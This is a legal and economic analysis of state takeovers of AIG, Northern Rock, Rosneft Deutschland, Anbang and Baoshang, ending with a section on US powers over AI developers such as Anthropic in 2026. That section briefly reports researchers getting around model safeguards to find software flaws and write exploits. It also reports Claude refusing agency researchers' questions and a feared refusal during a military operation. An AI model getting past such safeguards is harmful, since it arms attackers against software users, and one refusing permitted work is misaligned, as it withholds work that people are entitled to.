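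One possible innocent explanation is that the regulator found that the early money was real but much of the later money was not. SAIC was a founding shareholder, and Sinopec bought in a year later for 340 million yuan. Another 31 investors joined in 2014, when Anbang's registered capital rose from 12 billion to 61.9 billion yuan. But the regulator is not known to have published a finding for each shareholder, so outsiders cannot check whether every cancellation was justified.

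Pan, Li and Wang do not mention any payment to the former private holders. They probably received nothing, though a private settlement is possible.

The shareholders might also have received nothing under a no-rescue valuation. DW reported that a Shanghai court found Anbang's founder, Wu Xiaohui, had ordered fake fund injections to deceive regulators. Owners who put little of their own money into a company have a weak moral claim to compensation. But a company can have valuable assets even if its capital was fake. An independent valuer would have needed to estimate what Anbang's hotels, bank shares and other investments would sell for without state support, then subtract what Anbang owed to policyholders and lenders.

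Insurers paid for much of the rescue. They finance the fund, which had a balance of 116 billion yuan, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s Anbang Gets $9.7B Capital Injection to Bolster Solvency After Alleged Fraud* (2018). The injection used more than half of that balance. Brock Silvers, an investment manager in Shanghai, told the outlet that the money protected the banks that had funded Anbang and the people who had bought its products.

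The regulator promised that the fund would make an orderly exit (The Diplomat, *Anbang Fully Under State Ownership at Least for Now*, 2018). In July 2021, the fund offered its 98.23 per cent of Anbang's successor, Dajia, for 33.38 billion yuan (Insurance Journal, 2021). Sinopec put its small stake up for sale at the same time. The sellers then cut the combined price by a tenth to 30.12 billion yuan, but still received no bids (Asia Insurance Review, *Dajia Insurance fails to attract buyers in public auction*, 2021).

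The two sums are not directly comparable, so the gap between them does not necessarily mean that almost half the bailout money was lost. In 2019, Anbang's administrators set out to cut its registered capital from 61.9 billion to 41.5 billion yuan, according to Insurance Business' *Beijing slashes Anbang's registered capital by one-third*. Life Insurance International reported that Dajia started with 20.36 billion yuan of registered capital, almost exactly the size of that cut. About a third of Anbang's capital therefore seems to have gone to Dajia, while the rest stayed in the old company.

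The failed auction is still some evidence that the state did not get a bargain. Caixin's *Talk of Incentives Doesn't Entice Investors to Bid on Anbang Assets* (2021) took it as a sign that the government would find it hard to recover its investment. Unlike AIG's shareholders, Anbang's former owners therefore cannot point to a large public profit. They would have to argue that the authorities never established what the company was worth when they took it over.

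### Confiscation instead of compensation

Wu lost his interest in Anbang. The court that sentenced him to 18 years in prison in May 2018 also confiscated 10.5 billion yuan in assets, according to Intelligent Insurer. In another country, the state might have been working out how much to pay him as the company's main owner at that stage.

Compensation depends on what the shares were worth, but a court can confiscate shares from an owner convicted of a crime without valuing the company. A conviction is therefore very useful to a government that wants to take over a company cheaply. The owner has little standing to demand payment for something he acquired by fraud, and the public may see the loss as deserved punishment.

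But Wu's conviction cannot fully explain what happened at Anbang, because an administrative decision removed the shares before any court found him guilty. The regulator announced that it had revoked approval for the old capital on 4 April, after his trial but before the verdict. He had admitted in court to illicit fundraising, though, so the verdict was hardly in doubt.

The conviction also applied only to Wu. If any of the other private shareholders were genuine investors rather than fronts for him, their stakes were cancelled because of someone else's crime. In the Western cases, nobody had to prove that the owners had done anything wrong, and wrongdoing would not have changed the valuation.

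In August 2022, a Shanghai court similarly sentenced Xiao Jianhua, who controlled the Tomorrow Group, to 13 years in prison and fined the group about 55 billion yuan. A fine that large could absorb whatever value remained in the group's stakes.

### Baoshang and the Tomorrow Group firms

Baoshang Bank's shareholders lost everything when the bank went bankrupt. Caixin's *China Allows Baoshang Bank to Go Bankrupt in Final Cleanup* (2020) reports that the central bank said the original shareholders' equity and unprotected creditors' claims would be liquidated in accordance with the law. The 11 per cent of the bank that the Tomorrow Group did not own was presumably worthless too.

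A Beijing court ruled on Baoshang Bank's liquidation in February 2021. The bank had 447 million yuan in assets at the end of October 2020 and owed about 206 billion yuan more than it owned, according to Han (2021), in *Beijing Court Finalizes Baoshang Bank Liquidation*. By then two other banks had acquired its good assets, and it had no employees or business left. The court's figures do not show what the whole bank was worth on the day the state took it over, or whether the two banks paid a fair price for its assets.

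The shareholders are still very unlikely to have missed out on any money. At the end of 2017, 290 billion yuan of Baoshang's 556 billion yuan in assets were bad loans. The authorities later estimated its shortfall at 220 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s First Bank Failure in Decades* (2020). The shareholders' stake would have been worth something only if that estimate was far too high.

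Baoshang's creditors also took losses, and shareholders normally receive nothing until creditors are repaid. The bank wrote off a 6.5 billion yuan bond in full, and large creditors lost more than 30 billion yuan in total, according to Caixin's *Insolvent Baoshang Bank Won’t Pay Up on $1 Billion Bond* (2020).

Mengshang Bank, Baoshang's main successor, made a profit in 2024 for the fourth year in a row, according to *The Next Step for Deposit Insurance* (Ding and Zhang, 2025). But the profit was only 180 million yuan, before the expected losses from absorbing 12 village banks, and far smaller than the losses Baoshang left behind.

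Much less is known about what the owners of the nine Tomorrow Group firms received. Caixin's *Troubled Anbang*, a collection of news about fallen insurers, reports that one of the firms, Tian'an Property Insurance, defaulted on a $730 million bond in 2025 and said it was not solvent enough to repay. Its shares were probably worthless. The other firms may have been in better financial shape, so their shares were not necessarily worthless.

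Chinese owners can also end up owing money. *金融机构股东加重责任的归责逻辑与制度改进*, by the legal scholar Zhai (2025), describes rules under which the controlling shareholder of a weak financial company may have to put in more capital. This departs from the usual principle that shareholders risk only what they invested. The 2022 draft of China's Financial Stability Law would have gone further, according to *解读金融稳定法草案系列（二）*, by the law firm Han Kun (2022). The formula's result for a controlling shareholder could then be negative.

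### Zero with and without a valuation

Northern Rock's shareholders and Anbang's private shareholders apparently both received nothing, but only Northern Rock's could see how officials had reached that figure. They knew the assumptions and the discount on the mortgages, so they could work out what would have to change for their shares to have value. Anbang's owners were told that some of the capital was illegal, which was a reason to cancel shares but did not show whether the insurer was worth anything.

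Without a valuation, outsiders cannot tell whether Anbang had no value left for shareholders when the state took it over, or whether the state took a valuable company without paying for it. The missing valuation therefore does not show that the owners deserved more. The distinction matters most for companies that are still solvent, because their owners would receive something under a valuation that assumes no rescue.

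Western governments did not always do better. Nobody valued AIG's shares for compensation in September 2008, and shareholders learned what a judge thought they had lost only because Starr sued. Germany is not known to have published a valuation of Gazprom Germania. Britain published its method for valuing Northern Rock, but this did little to reassure shareholders who thought the assumptions had determined the result in advance.

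China may yet adopt clearer rules. The 2024 draft of the Financial Stability Law includes a comparison with bankruptcy that is close to a no-rescue test. In September 2026, the insurance regulator also proposed revising the Insurance Law to set out formal procedures for unwinding failed insurers, according to Caixin's *China Proposes Sweeping Insurance Law Overhaul to Tighten Shareholder Oversight* (2026). But the revision would also give regulators more power to trace illicit capital, which could make it easier to cancel shares without valuing them, as happened at Anbang.

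## Whether courts could review the takeover

Owners took governments to court over AIG, Northern Rock and Rosneft Deutschland, but none got their company back or won any money. Only one judge found a takeover illegal. He ruled on the AIG case nearly seven years after the US government gained control of the company, and he awarded no damages. It is unclear whether any owner of the Chinese companies tried to sue.

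A court can protect an owner only if the owner has the right to sue and the court then either stops the takeover in time or awards money afterwards. An owner can easily have the right to sue but little chance of either outcome.

The table shows the number of days from when the state gained control to the first ruling on whether it had acted lawfully. The AIG figure excludes a separate suit against the New York Fed for breach of fiduciary duty, which a New York court dismissed in 2012.

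| Takeover | State gains control | First ruling on legality | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 18 September 2008 | 15 June 2015 | 2,461 | Illegal, but no damages; appeal judges threw out the ruling in 2017 |
| Northern Rock | 22 February 2008 | 13 February 2009 | 357 | Compensation scheme lawful |
| Rosneft Deutschland, 2022 order | 16 September 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 179 | Trusteeship lawful |
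| Rosneft Deutschland, 2026 order | Already in control | None by October 2026 | – | Case on hold |
| Anbang, Baoshang and the nine Tomorrow Group firms | 2018 to 2020 | None known | – | Unclear whether anyone sued |

### Who may sue

Starr International sued the US government in 2011, and more than 274,000 other AIG shareholders joined the case. Starr had to overcome a basic rule of company law that if someone harms a company, the right to sue normally belongs to the company, even though its shareholders lose money too. A shareholder can sometimes bring a "derivative" suit on the company's behalf, but usually has to ask the directors to sue first, and any money recovered goes to the company.

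In January 2013 AIG's directors refused to sue, and the trial judge, Thomas Wheeler, dismissed the derivative claims. He let Starr continue with direct claims, in which the shareholders sought money for themselves. In 2015 he found that the government had no legal authority to demand AIG's shares.

In *Starr International Company v. US* (2017), the Federal Circuit ordered the dismissal of the claims over the government's 79.9 per cent stake because those claims belonged to AIG. It did not decide whether he was right. Sharon Prost, the chief judge, applied the law of Delaware, where AIG is incorporated. Under that law, who owns a claim depends on who suffered the harm and who would receive any remedy. If the government demanded too many shares for its loan, AIG overpaid for the money, and each shareholder lost out only because the whole company did.

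Starr replied that the government had in effect seized four-fifths of the shareholders' shares. Prost disagreed because AIG had issued new shares and the shareholders had kept all their old ones.

Delaware law makes an exception when a controlling shareholder has a company issue it too many shares for too little in return. Starr argued that the government had controlled AIG since 16 September 2008, when AIG had no other lender. The judges assumed that the government had this leverage but held that it did not amount to control. The government would have counted as a controller only if it had owed the shareholders a duty of loyalty, as a majority owner does, or had actually been directing AIG's business.

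Starr's argument had some support, since the chief executive the government chose had started work four days before AIG signed the agreement that promised the shares. But the directors who approved the agreement were already on the board before the rescue, and they could still have chosen bankruptcy.

The rule that directors decide whether a company sues protects shareholders poorly in an emergency. Those directors may have accepted the government's terms themselves, and the company may still depend on government money. AIG's directors had more freedom by January 2013, because the government had sold its last shares in the company a month earlier. They still had good reason to refuse to sue, since many Americans were furious that AIG might sue the taxpayers who had saved it.

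Starr did have the right to sue over AIG's reverse stock split in June 2009, because by then the government was AIG's controlling shareholder. The split merged every 20 ordinary shares into one. This cut the number of issued shares from about 3 billion to 150 million but left the number AIG was allowed to issue at 5 billion, which made room for the government to convert its preferred stock. Shareholders had just voted down a more direct way of making room, so Starr suspected the split was a scheme to get around their vote.

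The judges upheld Wheeler's finding that the main purpose of merging the shares was to keep AIG on the New York Stock Exchange, which was threatening to remove companies whose shares traded below a dollar. Starr itself had voted for the merger, which probably weakened its case.

Rosneft had less trouble getting into court. The German government argued that companies controlled by the Russian state had no right to sue. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) rejected this argument in *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns*. The trusteeship had taken away voting rights that German company law gives owners, and the Energy Security Act limits the government's power partly to protect owners. Neither law makes an exception for foreign or state-owned shareholders.

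The two German subsidiaries had also joined the suit in October 2022, but they dropped out on 15 February 2023, a week before the hearings began. The court did not explain why, but it was probably because the trustee could by then give orders to their managers. If German law had allowed only the companies to sue, as American law did with AIG, the case might have ended when they withdrew.

### The hearing Rosneft did not get

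German law normally requires a hearing before the order, which is an owner's earliest chance to object. The economics ministry said its talks with Rosneft Deutschland had met this requirement. The court disagreed, because the ministry had not made it clear enough that it was planning a trusteeship, and the owners had not taken part in the talks.

But the ministry could skip the hearing if even a very short one would probably have delayed the order too long. The court said it had to apply this exception strictly because the right to a hearing is a basic part of fair procedure.

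According to the judgment, the ministry knew that Rosneft Deutschland's managers had warned on 26 July 2022 that Russia was likely to retaliate against a trusteeship. In mid-August, people inside the companies told the ministry in confidence that the owners were trying to withdraw capital through advance payments for oil. Staff had reportedly received three months' pay in advance.

On 19 August, Rosneft Deutschland's Russian parent asked it to pay earlier for its crude. The company had been paying by the middle of the month after delivery. The parent now wanted payment for the whole month's oil in the middle of the delivery month, when two weeks of deliveries were still to come. It said this would ensure uninterrupted supplies, which the court took as a threat to cut off the oil.

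By 29 August, the ministry had reports that Rosneft Deutschland's parent wanted to be paid up to six months in advance. At about €300 million of oil a month, that could come to €1.8 billion, which was all the cash Rosneft Deutschland had.

Officials set out the case for and against a hearing in a memo on 1 September, and the minister's department issued the order 13 days later. The court's main concern was the warning a hearing would give Rosneft rather than the time it would take, and 13 days does seem long enough for a short one. The ministry could reasonably fear that Rosneft would use even a few days to empty the companies, as the ministry believed Gazprom had tried to do with Gazprom Germania.

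The court's reasoning is convincing on these facts, but it would apply to many other owners. Anyone who controls a company can usually move its money quickly, so officials who distrust an owner will often be able to argue for acting without notice.

### Stopping a takeover in time

Rosneft's owners sued on 13 October 2022, four weeks after the takeover. The court held four days of hearings and questioned five witnesses before giving judgment on 14 March 2023. The same day, the ministry announced a six-month extension of the order, which was due to expire the next day, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2023).

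Rosneft's case was decided quickly for its size, partly because the law sent it straight to Germany's highest administrative court. This also left Rosneft with no ordinary appeal. The law firm Reed Smith thought a complaint to the Constitutional Court was possible in theory but had little chance of success.

A win would have been worth more to Rosneft than one day of control, because the company had also asked the court to make the government undo everything done under the trusteeship and disclose the instructions given to the managers. A win would also have made an extension much harder for the ministry to justify.

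Rosneft argued that only a few business partners had caused trouble and that the companies were still doing their job. It also claimed that Germany was using the trusteeship to impose an oil embargo without a legal basis. The court found that the ministry had acted because of signs that capital was about to leave. It asked what a reasonable official could have believed in mid-September 2022, so Rosneft could not win by showing that the companies later turned out to be safe. This standard is fair to officials who must act on incomplete information, but it makes a takeover harder to challenge afterwards.

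Northern Rock's shareholders had almost no chance to stop the nationalisation in the five days between its announcement and the transfer of their shares. British courts also cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare that it breaches human rights, but the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. So the shareholders contested the compensation instead.

AIG's directors agreed to the deal in one evening, and a court would have been reluctant to block a loan if that meant bankruptcy the same night. American judges can rule quickly when the government takes a company by order, as they did after President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, but AIG's shareholders had no such order to challenge.

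### A court ruling within 24 hours

The Dodd-Frank Act requires the Treasury to petition a court before the government can take over a failing financial company whose directors object. The court then notifies the company and holds a confidential hearing, both within 24 hours of the petition.

The judge can consider only whether the company is a financial company as the Act defines it and whether it is in default or in danger of default. The judge can reject the Treasury's findings on these points only if they were "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that they had no reasonable basis. The judge cannot consider whether the company's failure would threaten the financial system, although such threats are the main reason the power exists.

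If the company wins, it could still be taken over, because the judge has to give the Treasury written reasons and a chance to correct its petition and file it again. A company that loses can appeal within 30 days, but no court can suspend the takeover in the meantime.

The Act also gives directors little reason to object. Shareholders cannot hold them liable for consenting in good faith, and if they consent, there is no court hearing. Secrecy makes it difficult for shareholders to pressure the directors, since anyone who recklessly reveals the petition before the takeover can go to prison for up to five years.

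The secrecy is sensible because news of the petition could start a run on the company. It also solves the German ministry's problem of warning the owner, but only partly, because the company still learns of the plan and has a day to move money.

The American procedure gives the company an earlier hearing than the German one does, but a much weaker review. A judge with one day and no time to question witnesses could probably catch an obvious abuse, such as the seizure of a healthy company, but could hardly test a disputed valuation of a bank's assets. The government is not known to have used the procedure, so nobody can say how judges would handle it. A group of states challenged the law, but an appeals court ruled in 2015 that their case was premature.

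### Money after the event

Wheeler called the Federal Reserve's demand for AIG shares an "illegal exaction", meaning the government took money or property without legal authority. This differs from a taking, in which the government has the authority but must pay for what it takes. Since Wheeler found no authority, he did not decide whether there had also been a taking.

The judge in the AIG bailout lawsuit found "no law permitting the Federal Reserve to take over a company" in return for a loan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former AIG CEO wins bailout lawsuit, but court awards no damages*. The Federal Reserve insisted that the rescue was legal and its terms appropriately tough.

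Whether the Federal Reserve could legally take shares in AIG in return for its loan is still unresolved. Evan Wallach, one of the appeal judges, thought that the law did not forbid it, but his two colleagues declined to rule on the question. Congress may have shared his view. In October 2008, it required the Federal Reserve to report any equity it received for such loans, which would make little sense if taking equity were illegal. But the Federal Reserve has made many emergency loans under this power, and AIG's is the only one for which the government received shares. The Supreme Court declined to hear Starr's appeal in 2018.

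If other courts followed Wheeler in awarding no damages, the government could break the law without paying damages whenever it rescued a company that was about to fail. Under the same approach, a government that illegally took a healthy company would owe large damages, because the shares would have kept their value without help. Late review therefore protects owners much better when their company didn't need rescuing.

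Prost was uneasy about one version of this argument, Wallach's suggestion that Starr might not have suffered any real injury. She thought it odd to say that shareholders are not injured when the government dilutes their stake, but she left open how much the injury was worth.

Northern Rock's shareholders based their first case on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property and requires a fair balance between owners and the public. They argued that Parliament had designed the compensation scheme to pay them nothing, even though the bank still had considerable assets. The High Court rejected the case in February 2009, and the Court of Appeal dismissed their appeal on 28 July.

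Lord Justice Laws, who gave the main appeal judgment, held that Parliament could reasonably treat the shares as worthless without government support. Head of Legal, a legal blog that openly sided with the government, reported that the test was whether Parliament's approach was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". This is very hard for a shareholder to prove, because the judges could uphold the scheme if a sensible legislature could have chosen it, even if they did not think it was the fairest available.

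Some of the shareholders then went to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Grainger and Others v. United Kingdom* (2012), the court rejected their application without a full hearing. It agreed that letting shareholders profit from state support would encourage other banks to rely on such support.

Courts reviewed the valuation separately. The Upper Tribunal upheld the figure of zero in June 2011, and the Court of Appeal agreed in May 2013, more than five years after the nationalisation. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds Northern Rock valuation* (2013), written by the chambers of the valuer's lawyers, notes that the judges split two to one over how to interpret the assumption that public support had been withdrawn.

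The split suggests that the shareholders had a serious argument about the wording of the law. If one more judge had agreed with them, the valuer might have had to start again, and the Treasury could have owed money for a bank whose main business it had sold to Virgin Money at the start of 2012.

German courts have not yet had to value Rosneft's loss. The Federal Administrative Court held that the ministry did not have to decide on compensation when it ordered the trusteeship, because Rosneft kept its shares. The Energy Security Act also limits compensation for a trusteeship to owners who can invoke the property guarantee in the German constitution, and a company controlled by a foreign state may not qualify. The court did not decide whether such a company does. It noted that Parliament had not meant to override investment treaties, so Rosneft may have a claim under international law.

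### The new suit against the indefinite trusteeship

Rosneft sued again on 30 March 2026, this time over the open-ended trusteeship that the ministry had ordered on 27 February. It filed with a regional court, the Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg, just to meet the deadline, without yet giving reasons, according to the dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Rosneft verklagt Bundesregierung wegen PCK-Raffinerie*. By October the case was on hold, according to a government answer reported in *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026).

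The new case could be harder for the government to win. In 2023, the judges upheld the Energy Security Act partly because a trusteeship lasted no more than six months at a time, so the ministry had to justify it again before every renewal. The new order has no end date, so the government cannot use that argument. Michael Kellner, a Green member of parliament, said the government had taken a high legal risk and would have been safer expropriating the company.

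The government can reasonably argue that the legal conditions for the trusteeship protect Rosneft as well as a fixed end date would. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the trusteeship can continue only while European sanctions prevent the company from doing business and this creates a risk such as a shortage of essential supplies in part of Germany. However, Rosneft would now have to notice for itself when these conditions were no longer met.

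### Suing a regulator in China

China's Administrative Litigation Law lets people and companies sue a government body if they think its decision has infringed their lawful rights. It excludes acts of state, such as decisions on defence and foreign affairs, but has no general exception for financial regulators. As written, the law should therefore allow an owner to challenge a regulatory takeover.

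It is less clear who could bring the case. Under a 2018 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, a company's shareholders' meeting or board can sue in the company's name if officials interfere with its right to run its business. But at Anbang, the takeover team had assumed the functions of both. Shareholders can also sue in their own names if they have a legal interest in the decision, but they might face the same objection as Starr, that the harm was to the company rather than to them.

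Anbang's private shareholders would probably have had a better case against the regulator's later decision to revoke its approval of their capital. That decision removed particular owners, so it would have been hard to argue that only the company had lost something.

If an owner did get into court, the regulator would have to prove that its decision was lawful and produce the evidence for it. That evidence could have filled some of the gaps in the public record on Anbang and Baoshang. The court must normally rule within six months of accepting a case, about as long as the German court took with Rosneft, though a higher court can allow more time.

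Stopping the takeover would be difficult because it continues during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it. The court can do so if, for example, the takeover would cause the owner irreparable loss and suspending it would not harm the public interest. Even if the court found the takeover illegal, it could leave it in place to avoid serious harm to the public interest. The State Compensation Law generally covers only direct losses, so the owner of a failing company might win the case and still receive nothing, as Starr did at trial.

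Chinese courts sometimes rule against financial regulators. In July 2018, Beijing's High Court cancelled an insider-trading penalty of about 130 million yuan that the securities regulator had imposed on an investor, Su Jiahong. But that case concerned one man's trades, and to reverse the takeover of Anbang, a judge would have had to overrule five national agencies on a matter of financial stability, in a system where courts answer to the Communist Party.

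Detention makes a lawsuit much less likely, though it does not remove the right to sue. The 2018 interpretation lets close relatives sue in a detained person's name. If they cannot reach him, they can file first and provide his authorisation later. The law also extends the usual six-month deadline when someone misses it for reasons outside his control.

These rules would have been little use to Wu Xiaohui, who was in custody and facing charges when the regulator took over Anbang. Suing the regulator would have antagonised the state while it was deciding how long to imprison him. His family may also have feared for themselves. He could not have used the same law to challenge his detention, because it does not cover police actions under criminal procedure.

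Not all of the other shareholders were in custody, but some had their own reasons to keep quiet. Anyone who had put up money on Wu's behalf would have faced questions about where it came from.

Informal control is even harder to challenge. The 2018 interpretation excludes "administrative guidance" from court review, meaning official advice that the recipient is legally free to ignore. This may cover what the insurance regulator told Anbang's managers before February 2018 and how Hainan province dealt with HNA. In both cases, an owner would first have had to show that officials had made a decision.

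It is uncertain whether anyone tried to challenge the takeover in court. Chinese courts do not publish all their rulings, and a court could have refused to hear an owner's case without the press noticing. A lack of reports would therefore not prove that nobody sued, or that those who stayed silent accepted the takeover.

### Does late review matter?

There is a strong case that late review is close to worthless. The US government had sold its last AIG shares two and a half years before Wheeler ruled. No owner in these cases recovered a company, and because officials had acted in an emergency, the judges gave them wide discretion. An owner who expects to lose control for years before a court rules may reasonably see little difference between the Western procedures and the Chinese one.

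The opposite view is that officials behave differently when they expect to end up in court, and there is good evidence that they did in Germany. The ministry wrote its memo on skipping the hearing before it issued the order, and the judges later relied on that memo. Germany also left the shares with Rosneft partly to avoid lawsuits over expropriation. This was valuable to Rosneft because it could still get its companies back one day.

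The American evidence is weaker. Legal doubts led the government to put its AIG shares in a trust, which changed the form of the takeover but not the government's 79.9 per cent stake. Britain's use of an independent valuer probably made its compensation scheme easier to defend but did not improve the outcome for shareholders.

The prospect of a lawsuit does not seem to have slowed any of these takeovers much. The German memo came only 13 days before the order, and the lawyers at AIG arranged the trust after the government had chosen the new chief executive. Some officials may have given up on a takeover because they feared losing in court, but those cases would not appear in a list of completed takeovers.

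Late court review seems to have influenced how governments took over companies more than whether or when they did so. It mattered most in Germany, where the owner could sue in its own name and got a ruling within six months. Review would probably matter more for a profitable company than for any of these companies, because a court could not find that the owner had lost nothing. Chinese officials may also care whether a court could find fault with them, but there is no known case from which to judge how much.

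## How Washington could take charge of a frontier AI developer

Within a day, the US government can stop an AI company from offering a model, but no existing law clearly lets the government run the company against its directors' wishes. To gain operating control of a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the president would probably need the directors' consent or a new law from Congress.

In 2026 the Trump administration used or threatened several weaker powers against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. The table lists the main powers, starting with those that give the government the least control.

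| Power | What the government gets | Operating control? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from government contracts | A way to put pressure on the company | No | Three days from ultimatum to announcement in 2026 |
| Export controls | A veto over foreign access | No | Took effect the same day in 2026 |
| Emergency economic powers | A veto over dealings that involve foreigners | No | Potentially a day |
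| Defense Production Act | Compulsory supply of the company's products | No | Threatened in 2026 but not used |
| Plant seizure under a 1948 law | Possession of facilities, if the company refuses a military order | Possibly | Untested on AI |
| Negotiated shares | Part ownership | Only if the company agrees to it | No known deal after months of talks |
| A new law | Whatever Congress grants | Yes, if Congress wants it | Probably weeks or longer |

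### A veto imposed in a day

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable or to Mythos 5, another new model. The requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Anthropic said it could not shut out only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It did so late the same day, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

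The letter reportedly followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. This could have let users direct the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Commerce can send such a letter to a single company without first publishing a rule, which helps explain the speed. Commerce cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep sensitive goods from foreign military intelligence services. But Mayer Brown thought the department was stretching its authority. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if it already had that power.

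A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter cancelled. Anthropic obeyed the letter, probably because its executives risked prison if they left the models on while the company argued about the law. Deliberately breaking export controls carries a sentence of up to 20 years.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the requirement, he ended it for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). There is no known ruling on whether the original letter was lawful.

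This was a veto rather than a takeover. Commerce did not appoint anyone to run Anthropic or tell the company what to train, and Anthropic's directors kept all their powers, so there is no control date. The government had not ordered Anthropic to cut off American users. Anthropic did so because it could not separate them from foreign users.

The veto still kept Anthropic's newest models off the market for two weeks, and the exemptions then gave officials a say in which organisations could use Mythos 5. The veto may also have slowed the company's research, because the letter restricted foreign employees. But a veto cannot make a company hand over a model or change the direction of its research, so a government that wanted either would need a different power.

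### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 could give the president a broader veto. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. He could use this power to stop an AI developer from taking foreign investment or selling to foreign customers.

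The Act does not let the president appoint a company's managers. It allows him to confiscate property only when the country is at war or under attack, and only from foreigners who took part in the hostilities. That power would not cover an American-owned developer.

Even the veto has gaps, because the Act exempts most trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020, judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. An AI developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too. That argument is far from certain to succeed, particularly for a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

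### Exclusion from government contracts

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about access to Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

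On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

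Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March.

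The government could act this fast because it was mainly using its power as a customer, but it did not get what it wanted. The move left the Pentagon with less access to Claude after a transition period of up to six months. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and officials gained no say in how the company ran its business.

The government can still gain control of a company that gives in to avoid exclusion. Anthropic feared that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the dispute. Unlike AIG in 2008, it could refuse because it had many other customers and investors.

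The administration also kept working with Anthropic when that suited it. The National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos in the spring, according to news reports that the court cited. The military used Claude during the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Two designations and two courts

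Hegseth had designated Anthropic under both a military procurement law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary" and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the first designation in a federal court in San Francisco and the second in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The two courts reached opposite conclusions.

Anthropic won the first ruling on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the military procurement law.

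On 8 April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the Pentagon's need to choose its own AI suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But they agreed to hear the case quickly, on 19 May.

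Lin made her main ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing before damaging its reputation and business. She ruled that the procurement law did not cover the company's conduct and did not allow Hegseth to ban military contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

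The government had argued that it could no longer trust the company. But Lin pointed out that a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The email was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well. But the company builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse a task during an operation.

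The appeal judges cited two incidents to support this fear, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Steptoe. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms.

Lin had considered what seem to be the same incidents and found them much less worrying. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation.

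The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law, like the military procurement law, required malicious intent. Anthropic would have won under that reading, because nobody on the court thought the company was malicious.

Both rulings stand, because they concern different laws. The designation under the 2018 Act is still in force, so contractors covered by it have to keep Anthropic's products out of their defence work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The designation does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

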